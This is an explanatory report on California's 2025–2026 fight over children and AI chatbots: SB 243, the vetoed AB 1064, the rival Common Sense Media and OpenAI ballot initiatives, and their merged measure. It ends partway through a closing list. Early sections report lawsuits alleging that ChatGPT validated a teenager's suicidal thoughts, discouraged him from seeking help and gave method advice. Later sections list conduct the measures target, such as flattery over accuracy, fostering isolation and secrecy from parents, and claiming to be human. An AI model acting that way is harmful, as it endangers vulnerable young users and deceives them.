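# The Common Sense Media and OpenAI ballot measures on AI and children in California

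## California's 2025 chatbot bills and how its ballot initiatives work

In October 2025 the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media filed a California ballot initiative on children's use of AI chatbots, and in December the AI company OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 the two organizations replaced their initiatives with a joint measure. It drew opposition, and they put it on hold while the Legislature considered the same questions. The Legislature then passed SB 1119, a law on chatbots and children, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026.

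Common Sense Media is a San Francisco nonprofit that many parents know for its age ratings of films, games and apps. Its founder and chief executive, Jim Steyer, also campaigns for laws on children and technology. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its policy chiefs were Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and Ann O'Leary, who had been Newsom's first chief of staff.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a partnership in January 2024 to produce AI guidelines and educational materials for families and teachers. In 2025, however, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a chatbot bill that Common Sense Media sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

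### Why the issue came up in 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, alleging that over several months ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and given him advice on methods. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) includes a staff summary of the case.

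In one earlier case, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company. The Raine case involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, so a law that covered only apps marketed as companions would not have applied. Much of the later argument over definitions concerns this distinction between companion apps and general-purpose assistants.

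Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Nearly three quarters had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. About a third used them for social or relational purposes, and roughly a third of users reported bad experiences, such as discomfort with something the chatbot did.

Adults were more divided than those figures might suggest. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reported a summer 2025 poll in which 46 percent of Californians were very or somewhat concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43 percent were not. Steyer told KQED that his group's polling found overwhelming support, across parties, for stronger protections for children. The two results are compatible, since a voter can favor rules for children without worrying about their own family.

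### The bill that Newsom signed

On October 13, 2025, the governor signed one chatbot bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed another, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. SB 243 excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

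Some duties apply whoever the user is. An operator must tell people they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it has made.

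Three further duties apply only when the operator *knows* that the user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The law includes a private right of action, so an injured person can sue without waiting for the state to act. A successful plaintiff can obtain a court order to stop the violation and recover legal fees, plus actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

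The knowledge requirement leaves an obvious gap, because SB 243 does not oblige operators to find out which users are children. Amendments of September 4 added this requirement, replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and exempted smart speakers and video games. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over these changes. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, still opposed the bill, mainly because the definition of a companion chatbot still covered general-purpose AI models. It also objected to the private right of action and preferred that only the Attorney General enforce the law.

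### The bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, went much further. It barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six things, which AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces from the final text:

- encouraging the child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating
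- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing for engagement in ways that override the safeguards above

Until January 2027, the ban would have covered only users the operator actually knew were children. After that, the operator would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child, which in practice means some form of age assurance (estimating or verifying age). The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

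SB 243 mostly regulates the precautions an operator takes, whereas AB 1064, by using the word "capable", would have regulated what the product might do. A language model's replies vary enough that no developer can promise it will never produce a given kind of answer. If a chatbot handled a conversation about dieting well 999 times in 1,000, the bill gave no threshold for deciding whether it was still foreseeably capable of encouraging an eating disorder. A cautious company lawyer would probably have said it was.

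In a letter of September 19, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a trade group, asked for a veto on behalf of itself, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations. CCIA argued that the definition of a companion chatbot might cover effectively all chatbots, and that companies would respond by shutting minors out. The California Legislature's own analysts also read the definition broadly. They wrote that it covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate lasting relationships, and named the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case.

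CCIA's other arguments varied in strength. It raised a serious constitutional objection about older teenagers, since the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011. But in part of its letter, CCIA objected to wording about chatbots "intended to be used" by children, which was not in the final text. It also estimated that, in the worst case, the state would lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. That estimate assumes California would miss out on the main economic gains from AI, which is hard to reconcile with a bill that withheld nothing from adults, even if it might have made many of them prove their age.

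Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that critics also said the bill would have forced chatbots to be factually accurate and left companies and regulators to decide what is true. That overstates the fifth item on the list, which concerned flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or safety. An honest mistake would not clearly have breached it. Still, opponents raised a fair question about how a chatbot should respond when a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real.

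In his veto message, Newsom supported the bill's goal and called the conduct it targeted "abhorrent", but he objected that restrictions this broad might unintentionally produce "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He wrote that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and how to judge its answers, and that the state cannot prepare them by keeping them away from it. He pointed to SB 243 as protection already in place and promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on it. He therefore accepted the industry's main practical argument, but he did not mention its complaints about private lawsuits or the First Amendment.

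In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Steyer blamed the technology lobby for the veto and said his organization would strengthen the bill that fall and try to get it through the Legislature in 2026. The bill's final votes, 60 to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate, exceeded the two thirds of each house needed for an override. The Legislature never attempted one, and it struck the veto from its agenda on January 22, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1064*. By then Steyer was also pursuing a ballot measure.

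### From filing to the ballot

Since 1911, Californians have been able to use ballot initiatives to pass laws without the Legislature's approval or the possibility of a governor's veto. Anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposal before the voters, and a simple majority enacts it. The proposal can be an ordinary law, called an initiative statute, or an amendment to the state constitution.

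The person who formally files an initiative, called its proponent, sends the full text to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee. The state refunds the fee if the measure makes the ballot within two years, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017). The Attorney General posts the text online for 30 days and forwards any public comments to the proponent.

During those 30 days, and for five days afterward, the proponents can change the text. Under the California Legislature's *Elections Code section 9002*, all the proponents must sign an amendment, and it must be "reasonably germane" to the theme, purpose or subject of the original, which is a loose test. In the leading case, the California Supreme Court's *Edmund G. Brown, Jr. v. The Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2016), the proponents of a juvenile justice initiative had deleted most of its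 text after public comment closed and added a constitutional amendment on parole for state prisoners generally. The court allowed this, reasoning that the comment period exists to give proponents feedback and that the Legislature had not ruled out substantive changes. A proponent can therefore post one text for comment and circulate a very different one. OpenAI and Common Sense Media used this window in January 2026, when they filed their joint measure as an amendment to OpenAI's December initiative.

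While this goes on, the state's Department of Finance and Legislative Analyst have 50 days from filing to estimate the measure's effect on public finances. The Attorney General then has 15 days to issue a title and summary, the official description that must appear on every petition. Campaigns can't collect signatures until then, so they may have to wait about 65 days after filing to start.

To qualify for the ballot, an initiative statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. For 2026, the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* lists these requirements as 546,651 and 874,641 signatures. The difference of roughly 328,000 signatures is a strong reason to propose a statute when an amendment isn't necessary.

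Proponents have at most 180 days to collect signatures, and often less because of the election calendar. A measure must qualify 131 days before the general election, and county officials must verify the signatures before then. For the November 3, 2026 election, the deadline was June 25. Lehane told KQED in January that collection would probably start in February, which left less than five months to collect and verify the signatures.

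Klaus and colleagues counted 2,152 initiatives submitted since California's initiative process began. Of these, 19 percent reached the ballot, and voters passed 35 percent of those, so about one in fifteen submitted initiatives has become law.

A measure with enough verified signatures is "eligible". It becomes "qualified" only on the 131st day before the election. Until then, only its proponents can decide to withdraw it, and they don't need the consent of the hundreds of thousands of people who signed it.

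If voters approve two conflicting measures, the provisions of the one with more yes votes prevail under Article II, section 10 of the State of California's *California Constitution*. The same section contains the feature of initiatives that most worries legislators. They can ordinarily rewrite a statute by passing another bill, but they can amend or repeal one enacted by voters only with voters' approval, unless the initiative itself permits otherwise. The drafters of an initiative therefore decide how much freedom future lawmakers will have to fix it. Because chatbots change quickly, a definition in an initiative could become outdated and might stay in force until the next statewide election.

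### The 2018 privacy deal

Because an approved initiative is hard to undo, a credible threat of one can push the Legislature to pass a law. The best-known technology example is from 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, financed an initiative to give consumers control over the personal data businesses hold about them. It became eligible for the ballot on June 25, three days before the deadline.

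Mactaggart offered to withdraw his initiative if the Legislature passed an acceptable privacy bill first. On June 28, the Assembly approved AB 375 by 69 to 0 and the Senate by 36 to 0, Capitol Weekly reported. Governor Jerry Brown signed it within two hours of the Assembly vote, and Mactaggart and his co-proponent, Mary Ross, withdrew the initiative the same day. The law became the California Consumer Privacy Act.

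The bill left out parts of his initiative. The initiative would have let consumers sue over data breaches without proving injury, and let consumers and whistleblowers enforce the measure, according to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018). The bill kept a right to sue, but only over breaches that exposed unencrypted personal information.

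Mactaggart acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018) that wealthy people who can pay for signatures gain enormous leverage over lawmakers, but he defended this as a counterweight to industries with their own influence in the Capitol. The soda industry used this leverage too. That same week, it withdrew an initiative that would have made local taxes harder to pass, in return for a 12-year ban on local soda taxes. It had spent more than $7 million gathering signatures. Assemblyman Jim Wood compared the week's bargaining to extortion.

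Mactaggart and his allies also gave up protection against later changes when they accepted a bill instead of a vote. Legislators soon published the first amendments to the new privacy law. IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* reported that everyone involved in the deal had known this would happen.

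## The two rival initiatives, October to December 2025

Steyer filed the California Kids AI Safety Act on October 22, nine days after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. It reused much of the vetoed bill's language and went further, according to *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, an update from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Steyer then amended the text, and state officials reviewed the amended version and cleared it for signature gathering on December 26. By then OpenAI had a competing initiative, which a lawyer named Thomas Hiltachk had filed on December 5.

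### The Common Sense initiative

The main provision barred businesses from making an AI product available to anyone under 18 if the product posed an "unacceptable risk". The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), a review by the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, lists what fell into that category:

- systems that collect or process a child's biometric data, such as fingerprints or facial structure
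- systems that assess a child's emotional state, outside a limited medical context
- systems that scrape images of children's faces from the internet or surveillance footage without parental consent
- companion chatbots capable of certain harmful activities, such as encouraging a child toward dangerous behavior

The October filing's list of these chatbot activities closely followed the one in AB 1064. It also kept the bill's word "capable," and therefore the risk that a cautious company would bar minors entirely.

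The Legislative Analyst's Office noted that some companies could respond by limiting certain AI features or restricting use by people under 18. It raised this only because lower profits could reduce tax revenue, and it called the outcome uncertain. Newsom had given the same outcome as his reason for the veto.

The measure's amended text also widened the definition of a companion chatbot by removing SB 243's exclusions for video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. A talking game character or a smart speaker could therefore have counted as one if it met the rest of the definition.

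The October wording was narrower than SB 243's in one respect. It described a system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship and asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". A general-purpose assistant that only answers what a user types might not have met that definition, although the campaign cited Adam Raine's death, which involved ChatGPT, as a reason for the measure.

The official descriptions also leave it a little unclear how far the rest of the measure applied to general-purpose assistants. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes the covered products as those intended for children, those that process children's personal information and those applied directly to children. The California Attorney General's petition summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), refers to products "likely to be used by children". Many teenagers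 use ChatGPT, so it could have been covered for processing their personal information, even though their use alone does not make it a product intended for children.

#### State oversight

The California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would have had to build a regulatory system for AI products that children use. It would have rated each product's risk as low, moderate, high or unacceptable, based on factors such as the content a child might see and how the product might influence emotions and behavior. In the October text, high-risk products included those that affect educational outcomes or target advertisements at children.

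High-risk products would have been assessed before and after release. The department would have certified independent auditors to inspect products and send it their findings. It would have run a public database with summaries of audits and third-party complaints. Developers would have had to register their products and label each with its risk level.

AB 1064 had no comparable system in its final form. This matters for the "capable" problem because, with such a system, regulators could in principle have worked out over time what an acceptable chatbot looked like. But the measure itself banned certain companion chatbots, so the department could not have rated those as merely high-risk.

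#### Data and lawsuits

California already requires businesses to get explicit consent before selling or sharing the personal information of anyone under 16, and a parent must give that consent if the child is under 13. The initiative proposed raising the age from 16 to 18, which would extend the consent requirement to 16- and 17-year-olds. The October text also required consent before a company trained AI models on what children typed.

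The Department of Justice could have sought $25,000 per violation. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could have sued for $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or for three times their actual damages, whichever was greater. The cap did not apply to the tripled damages, so a family that proved $600,000 in losses could have sought $1.8 million.

The same damages would also have been available in lawsuits against AI and social media companies that failed to take appropriate steps to avoid injuring children. The measure would thus have created a substantial new liability for social media platforms, though most news coverage treated it as a chatbot law. The damages would have been in addition to any remedy under existing law, including the right to sue in SB 243.

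#### Schools and costs

State law already required school districts to adopt a policy limiting or prohibiting smartphones by July 2026. The initiative would have required a ban by July 2027 on all internet-enabled devices, including tablets and smartwatches, with exceptions and a way for parents to reach their children. A state commission would also have reviewed the AI literacy content in the mathematics, science and history curriculum frameworks every three years.

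Penalties and registration fees would have gone into a new Children's AI Safety Fund. The fund would have paid for enforcement first, then the curriculum work, then the device policy, and finally grants to prepare children to use AI safely. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated regulatory and court costs at potentially tens of millions of dollars a year, and curriculum costs at up to a couple of million. Fees and penalties would have offset some or all of these costs.

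### Common Sense's case for the bans

The campaign argued mainly by comparing AI with social media. In SecurityBrief's *California proposes strict AI safety rules to protect children* (2025), Steyer said that companies had used children "as guinea pigs" and created a mental health crisis, and that the state should not repeat the mistake with AI. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, backed the measure on similar grounds. The campaign named Raine, Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta as young people who had come to harm after using chatbots.

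The campaign's website also compared AI with other children's products, arguing that if a toy, car seat or crib hurts a child, people expect the manufacturer to act. This is a good argument for audits and liability, but a weaker one for a ban based on what a chatbot is capable of, because a crib, unlike a chatbot, behaves much the same way each time and an inspector can test it against a fixed standard.

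The launch also relied on a statistic that seems to have been inflated as it was repeated, though the case for regulation doesn't depend on the larger number. SecurityBrief reported data suggesting that nearly three in four California teenagers "now interact" with companion chatbots. The similar figure in Common Sense Media's survey from that spring was the share of teenagers nationwide who had ever tried one, and fewer used them regularly.

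### The OpenAI initiative

Hiltachk was the proponent of the four-page *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025). The filing does not name OpenAI, but a company spokesperson confirmed OpenAI's involvement to the Sacramento Bee in late December, as reported in Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*.

The operative text restates SB 243 almost word for word, including the definition of a companion chatbot and its exclusions, the self-harm protocol and the annual report. As in SB 243, the extra duties toward children, such as the break reminder every three hours, apply only to a user who the operator "knows is a minor". The text also allows the same damages in lawsuits.

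The initiative's filed text contains neither age verification nor parental controls, although KFI AM 640's *OpenAI Proposes AI Safety Ballot Measure in California* reported that it sought to introduce both. Like SB 243, the text does not require an operator to find out which users are children, and it gives parents no tools for supervising a child's account.

| | Common Sense initiative | OpenAI initiative |
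| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion chatbots for minors | Ban on those capable of listed harms | Allowed, with disclosures, break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors |
| State oversight | Risk ratings, independent audits, public database | Annual report on suicide prevention |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | None specified |
| Damages for injured users | $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) or three times actual damages, whichever is greater | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
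| Data and schools | Consent rule up to age 18, device ban, AI literacy | No provisions |
| Changes by the Legislature | Majority vote | Two-thirds vote, and only to further the measure's purposes |

If a court found 50 violations and $30,000 in actual losses, the Common Sense initiative would have allowed $250,000 in damages and the OpenAI initiative $50,000. In practice the gap could have been wider, because the Common Sense text prohibited more conduct and so created more grounds to sue.

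### What repeating an existing law would have changed

SB 243 was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, regardless of OpenAI's initiative. If voters had approved the initiative that November, chatbot companies' duties would have stayed essentially the same, but approval would have changed how the law could be amended and what happened to the rival measure.

As an ordinary statute, SB 243 can be amended by a simple majority in each house and the governor's signature.

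Amending OpenAI's initiative would have required a two-thirds vote in each house of the Legislature, and any amendment would have had to be "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure". The Common Sense initiative would have let the Legislature amend it by majority vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025).

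The two-thirds rule alone might not have stopped a popular bill, since AB 1064 had passed both houses by more than that. The requirement that amendments further the initiative's purposes could have been a bigger obstacle. One stated purpose was to ensure that SB 243 "is implemented as intended", and a company could have argued in court that a much stricter rule did not further that purpose. Legislators might have answered that another stated purpose was to let the law keep pace with technology, or they might have put new rules in a separate statute. The initiative's duties were expressly in addition to those in other laws, which would have helped them. Still, strengthening SB 243 in any way would have carried a new legal risk.

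The same restriction would also have prevented a bare majority of a future Legislature from weakening SB 243. This would have benefited children's advocates, but only modestly, because their main complaint was that the law was already too weak.

#### The conflict clauses

Both initiatives had a conflict clause. OpenAI's applied to other measures on the same subject and named one of them, the California Kids AI Safety Act. If voters approved both, the one with more yes votes would take effect and the other would be void.

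If the same number of people voted on each measure, with 58 percent approving OpenAI's and 55 percent approving Common Sense's, OpenAI's would take effect. The whole Common Sense initiative would be void, including its school device ban and data rules, even though OpenAI's measure addresses neither subject. Under the state constitution's default rule, the Common Sense initiative would lose only the provisions that conflict with OpenAI's.

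If the percentages are reversed, the Common Sense initiative takes effect and OpenAI's is void. SB 243 then remains an ordinary law, as amended by the Common Sense initiative.

Voters could vote yes on both measures, which gave OpenAI's milder one an advantage. Every supporter of the Common Sense initiative might also have voted for OpenAI's, perhaps thinking that two protections were better than one. Another 3 percent who supported only OpenAI's measure would then have been enough to void the stricter Common Sense initiative.

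OpenAI could also have benefited if both measures had failed, because SB 243, the law its initiative copied, would have stayed in place. KFI AM 640 reported that two competing measures could confuse voters and reduce the chances of either passing. Klaus and colleagues wrote that Californians tend to vote no when in doubt.

### OpenAI's stated purpose and its critics

The initiative's findings instead presented it as a response to "opponents of AI" who had tried to block SB 243 before it could take effect and to impede innovation, jobs and growth. This is hard to accept, because no initiative on the November 2026 ballot could have stopped a law from taking effect in January 2026, and the Common Sense initiative built on SB 243 and preserved the law's right to sue.

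OpenAI's public position was more persuasive. According to KFI AM 640, the company argued that AI should be safe for children to learn with, and that the state should not ban them from it entirely. Newsom had made much the same argument in his veto message. This is a reason to oppose the Common Sense initiative, but it doesn't explain why voters needed to pass SB 243 again.

Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the filing "cynically designed to hijack my legislation" in a statement on December 11. He said it would make the law exceptionally difficult to strengthen, as he planned to do in the coming session. He also linked the filing to the technology industry's failed attempt to have Congress override state AI laws. CalMatters (2026) reported that other critics called the move manipulative and saw it as a way to thwart stronger protections.

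The text mostly supports the critics. It would have added no protection that California did not already have, made the existing law harder to change, and voided a stricter rival that it named. This does not prove what OpenAI's executives intended. They may have wanted a bargaining position more than a vote, much as Mactaggart did in 2018.

President Trump signed an executive order in December to start legal challenges to state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Klaus and colleagues pointed out that the order suggested leaving lawful child-safety rules to the states. This gave the industry another reason to care about a California law on children and chatbots, since companies could not count on the federal government to remove it.

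### Polling and money

The published polls provide little evidence of how either initiative would have done. In the summer of 2025, before either was filed, Klaus and colleagues asked Californians, "How concerned are you about family members using AI for social companionship", and found them almost evenly split. Their article gives no sample size, and the question covered relatives of any age.

The Argument, an online magazine, conducted a national poll on whether AI companies should be liable for what their chatbots tell people. Between 72 and 79 percent said yes, depending on the type of advice, according to MultiState, which did not report the sample size. This suggests that the right to sue might have been popular, but it is not evidence of support for the ban or the audits. A national poll taken before any campaign advertising is also weak evidence of how Californians would vote.

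Common Sense's campaign announced an initial $1 million from "concerned citizens", whom MultiState did not identify. That was not much for a statewide initiative. Ballotpedia put the average cost in California in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, the required 546,651 signatures would cost about $8.2 million, before advertising.

Steyer had until June 24 to submit signatures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2025), but the office recommended April 17 for petitions that counties would verify by random sample. To meet the earlier date, he would have needed nearly 4,900 valid signatures a day for 112 days. Wolffe counted 44 active initiatives that might compete for signatures. Three others concerned AI. One, from a nonprofit coalition and Poornima Ramarao, the mother of a former OpenAI employee, would have let a state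 board reverse conversions like OpenAI's from nonprofit to for-profit. The other two, from Bay Area resident Alexander Oldham, would have created state commissions to oversee AI companies.

At the end of December, Steyer could start collecting signatures, but OpenAI could not because the Attorney General had not yet issued an official title and summary for its initiative. The Attorney General had until early February to do so, and Hiltachk could still amend the initiative's text.

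## The merged measure of January 2026 and the objections to its text

On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they were dropping their rival initiatives and would jointly back a new one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the measure's author, and Steyer welcomed "OpenAI's full support".

Formally, the measure was OpenAI's. Hiltachk had submitted the new text the day before as an amendment to the company's December initiative. The cover letter to Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) states, "I am the proponent of the measure". Common Sense therefore had no formal power to amend or withdraw the measure, although it said it had written it.

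Filing deadlines probably explain this arrangement. The 35-day window for amending the Common Sense initiative had closed in November, while OpenAI's was still open, on day 34. A new filing would have restarted the state's review and could have delayed signature gathering until mid-March.

The measure was an initiative statute. Its text amends the Business and Professions Code, and both the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) and the Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) classify it as a statute. CalMatters and KQED both incorrectly reported that it would amend the state constitution, and CalMatters gave the higher signature requirement that applies to amendments.

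### Why the two sides made a deal

Lehane told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that OpenAI needed such trust for its "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI then faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused delusions or suicides. Lehane also hoped that the measure would become a model for other states, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. A common model would have spared OpenAI from following different rules in each state.

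Steyer said the measures were merged because competing measures would confuse voters. He told reporters that ideally the Legislature would quickly pass something similar, which would save the cost of a campaign. So he was already treating the measure partly as a way to pressure legislators.

Common Sense also had to explain why it no longer wanted to ban certain chatbots for minors. Robbie Torney, its senior director of AI programs, said in Government Technology's *Statewide AI Safety Measure Emerges for California Youth* that the new measure had "the same intent as our original measure" and would achieve it through a set of safety standards. This approach avoided the problem with the word "capable" in AB 1064, because a company can show that it took reasonable steps.

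### Which products and users it covered

On February 4, the heads of two advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent four legislative committee chairs a letter criticizing the measure. Representatives of six other organizations also signed. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) raised eight objections, some of which match the measure's text more closely than others.

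The new duties applied to "covered AI systems", meaning software open to the public that mainly simulates human conversation and adapts its replies over multiple interactions. This definition is wider than SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, because it does not require that the product be able to meet a user's social needs. Common Sense named ChatGPT as an example.

Bennett and colleagues argued that ChatGPT might fall under an exemption for commercial systems. That seems unlikely, since the exemption covers only systems "used solely for commercial use by business entities", and consumers use ChatGPT. Their objection about voice assistants was stronger. SB 243 exempts a smart speaker only if it does not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses. The merged measure exempted voice assistants on consumer devices from the new duties without that condition,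 so the maker of a talking toy could have claimed the exemption. The letter also objected to an exemption for video games, but SB 243 already contained that exemption.

Providers had to use technology that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and to act on the estimate unless they actually knew it was wrong. They could instead verify ages or rely on the age signals that phones and app stores must send from January 2027 under another California law, AB 1043. If a provider could not determine a user's age range, it had to apply default safeguards "appropriate to the risks".

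On the press call, Bruce Reed, Common Sense's head of AI, said that companies would have to apply child protections whenever they could not confirm a user's age with certainty, according to Government Technology. The text was weaker than that, because it let companies rely on an estimate. If the software estimated a 15-year-old's age as 20, the company would treat the account as an adult's unless it had actual knowledge of the child's age. The rule still went further than SB 243.

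Bennett and colleagues objected that the measure made AB 1043's system optional. They were largely right, because a provider "may" use the phone's signal in place of its own estimate. The measure also left it unclear which age would apply if the phone reported that a user was 15 and the company's software estimated 20.

### Risk assessments and "severe harm"

The measure required each provider to assess its child safety risks every year, take proportionate steps to reduce them and publish a child safety policy. It defined these risks as reasonably foreseeable risks of "severe harm", meaning "significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm, or threats of violence".

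The letter's most important objection was to this definition, which did not count depression or distress caused by sexual content as severe harm. A company could have found that its chatbot was making thousands of teenagers miserable and still have had no child safety risk to report, as long as it did not foresee physical injuries.

Bennett and colleagues overstated the definition's role, however, when they wrote that it underpinned the entire initiative. The rules on manipulation, parental controls, advertising and data do not depend on it. The measure also required providers to take reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders, and against graphic violence or explicit sexual content unsuitable for a child's age. But another clause limited these steps to what was consistent with the company's documented child safety risks, so those steps did depend on the narrow definition.

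The measure also required a crisis protocol. When a system determined that a child had expressed suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm, the provider had to offer support and refer the child to outside help. If the child's account was linked to a parent's, the provider also had to alert the parent "in a timely manner" when it detected a material risk of severe harm. It could withhold the alert if it had a reasonable basis to believe the alert was not in the child's best interest.

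The clause on alerting parents required only a "material risk that the child will suffer severe harm". Bennett and colleagues misread it as requiring certainty that a child "will" suffer harm. They correctly pointed out that it set no deadline and gave companies no guidance on a child's best interest. Some exception based on that interest is sensible, since a parent may be the reason a child is in danger. A larger gap is that the measure did not require children to link their accounts to a parent's, and without a link no parent would receive an alert.

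### Manipulation and romantic role-play

Providers had to tell children regularly that they were talking to an AI. They also had to take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a child to believe the system was human. The text gives examples:

- claims to be sentient, conscious or human
- outputs designed to promote isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the AI for emotional support
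- certain kinds of romantic role-play
- encouragement to keep secrets from parents
- statements that discourage breaks
- requests for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship

Most items on the list have little to do with whether a child thinks the system is human. A teenager can depend on a chatbot while knowing that it is software. A company could therefore have argued that the rule did not apply as long as the chatbot was open about being an AI. The Attorney General could have replied that the list expressly includes emotional dependence and that the measure's statement of purpose treats it as a separate problem. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, but the wording left room for the dispute.

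In its announcement, Common Sense promised that the measure would prevent AI systems from "simulating romantic relationships" with children. The measure's text restricted romantic role-play only if it involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct or materially interfered with real-world relationships. A chatbot could still have acted as a 13-year-old's boyfriend if it kept the conversation non-sexual and did not disrupt the child's other relationships.

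### Parental controls, advertising and data

Parents who linked their accounts could have set time limits, turned off the chatbot's memory of past conversations and decided whether the company could train AI on their child's data. They could also have blocked access for a child under 13. If the product let a child change a parent's settings, the provider would have had to notify the parent.

OpenAI already had similar plans. After the Raine family sued, it announced that parents would be able to link accounts, disable features such as memory and receive alerts when a teenager was in acute distress, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). These parts of the measure would have required OpenAI to change relatively little. They would still have benefited children, because a legal requirement binds competitors too and a company can't quietly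 drop it.

The advertising ban covered "cross-context behavioral advertising", which uses data about a person's activity on other companies' sites and apps. It did not cover ads based on what a child had just typed into the chatbot. The ban was narrower than the sponsors' phrase "child-targeted advertising" suggests.

The rule on selling or sharing personal information required a parent's consent up to age 18, whereas the original Common Sense initiative let teenagers aged 13 and over consent for themselves. Bennett and colleagues objected that an exception for "business purposes" might let companies train AI on children's conversations. Their underlying worry was sound, because the rule restricted only selling and sharing, and left it to parents to turn training off. They also thought OpenAI was probably exempt as a nonprofit. That is doubtful, because California and Delaware had agreed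 to a restructuring under which OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company.

### Independent audits

The measure would have required each provider to pay for an annual independent audit and send the report to the Attorney General. Auditors would have tested products through controlled test accounts, without access to real users' conversations. This would have protected privacy but made it harder to study dependence that develops over months of chatting.

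The audits also had no firm starting date. They would begin at least 180 days after the Attorney General adopted regulations, and the measure set no deadline for adopting them.

The full reports would have been confidential and exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General could publish industry-wide findings and give approved researchers anonymized data. Bennett and colleagues concluded that the public would be unable to tell which products were dangerous, but they overlooked a clause requiring the state to publish "high-level summaries" of the reports within 90 days of receiving each one. It isn't clear whether these summaries would have named the company or described its failures in useful detail.

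### What Common Sense gave up

The merged measure contained far more than OpenAI's December initiative, which mostly repeated existing law. But Common Sense had dropped many of its own proposals:

- the ban on companion chatbots capable of certain harms, and the bans on some uses of children's biometric and emotional data
- state risk ratings, product registration and a public database that included complaints
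- state penalties of $25,000 per violation
- the new private damages, including in suits against social media companies
- the school device ban, the AI literacy reviews and the Children's AI Safety Fund
- the Legislature's power to amend the measure by majority vote

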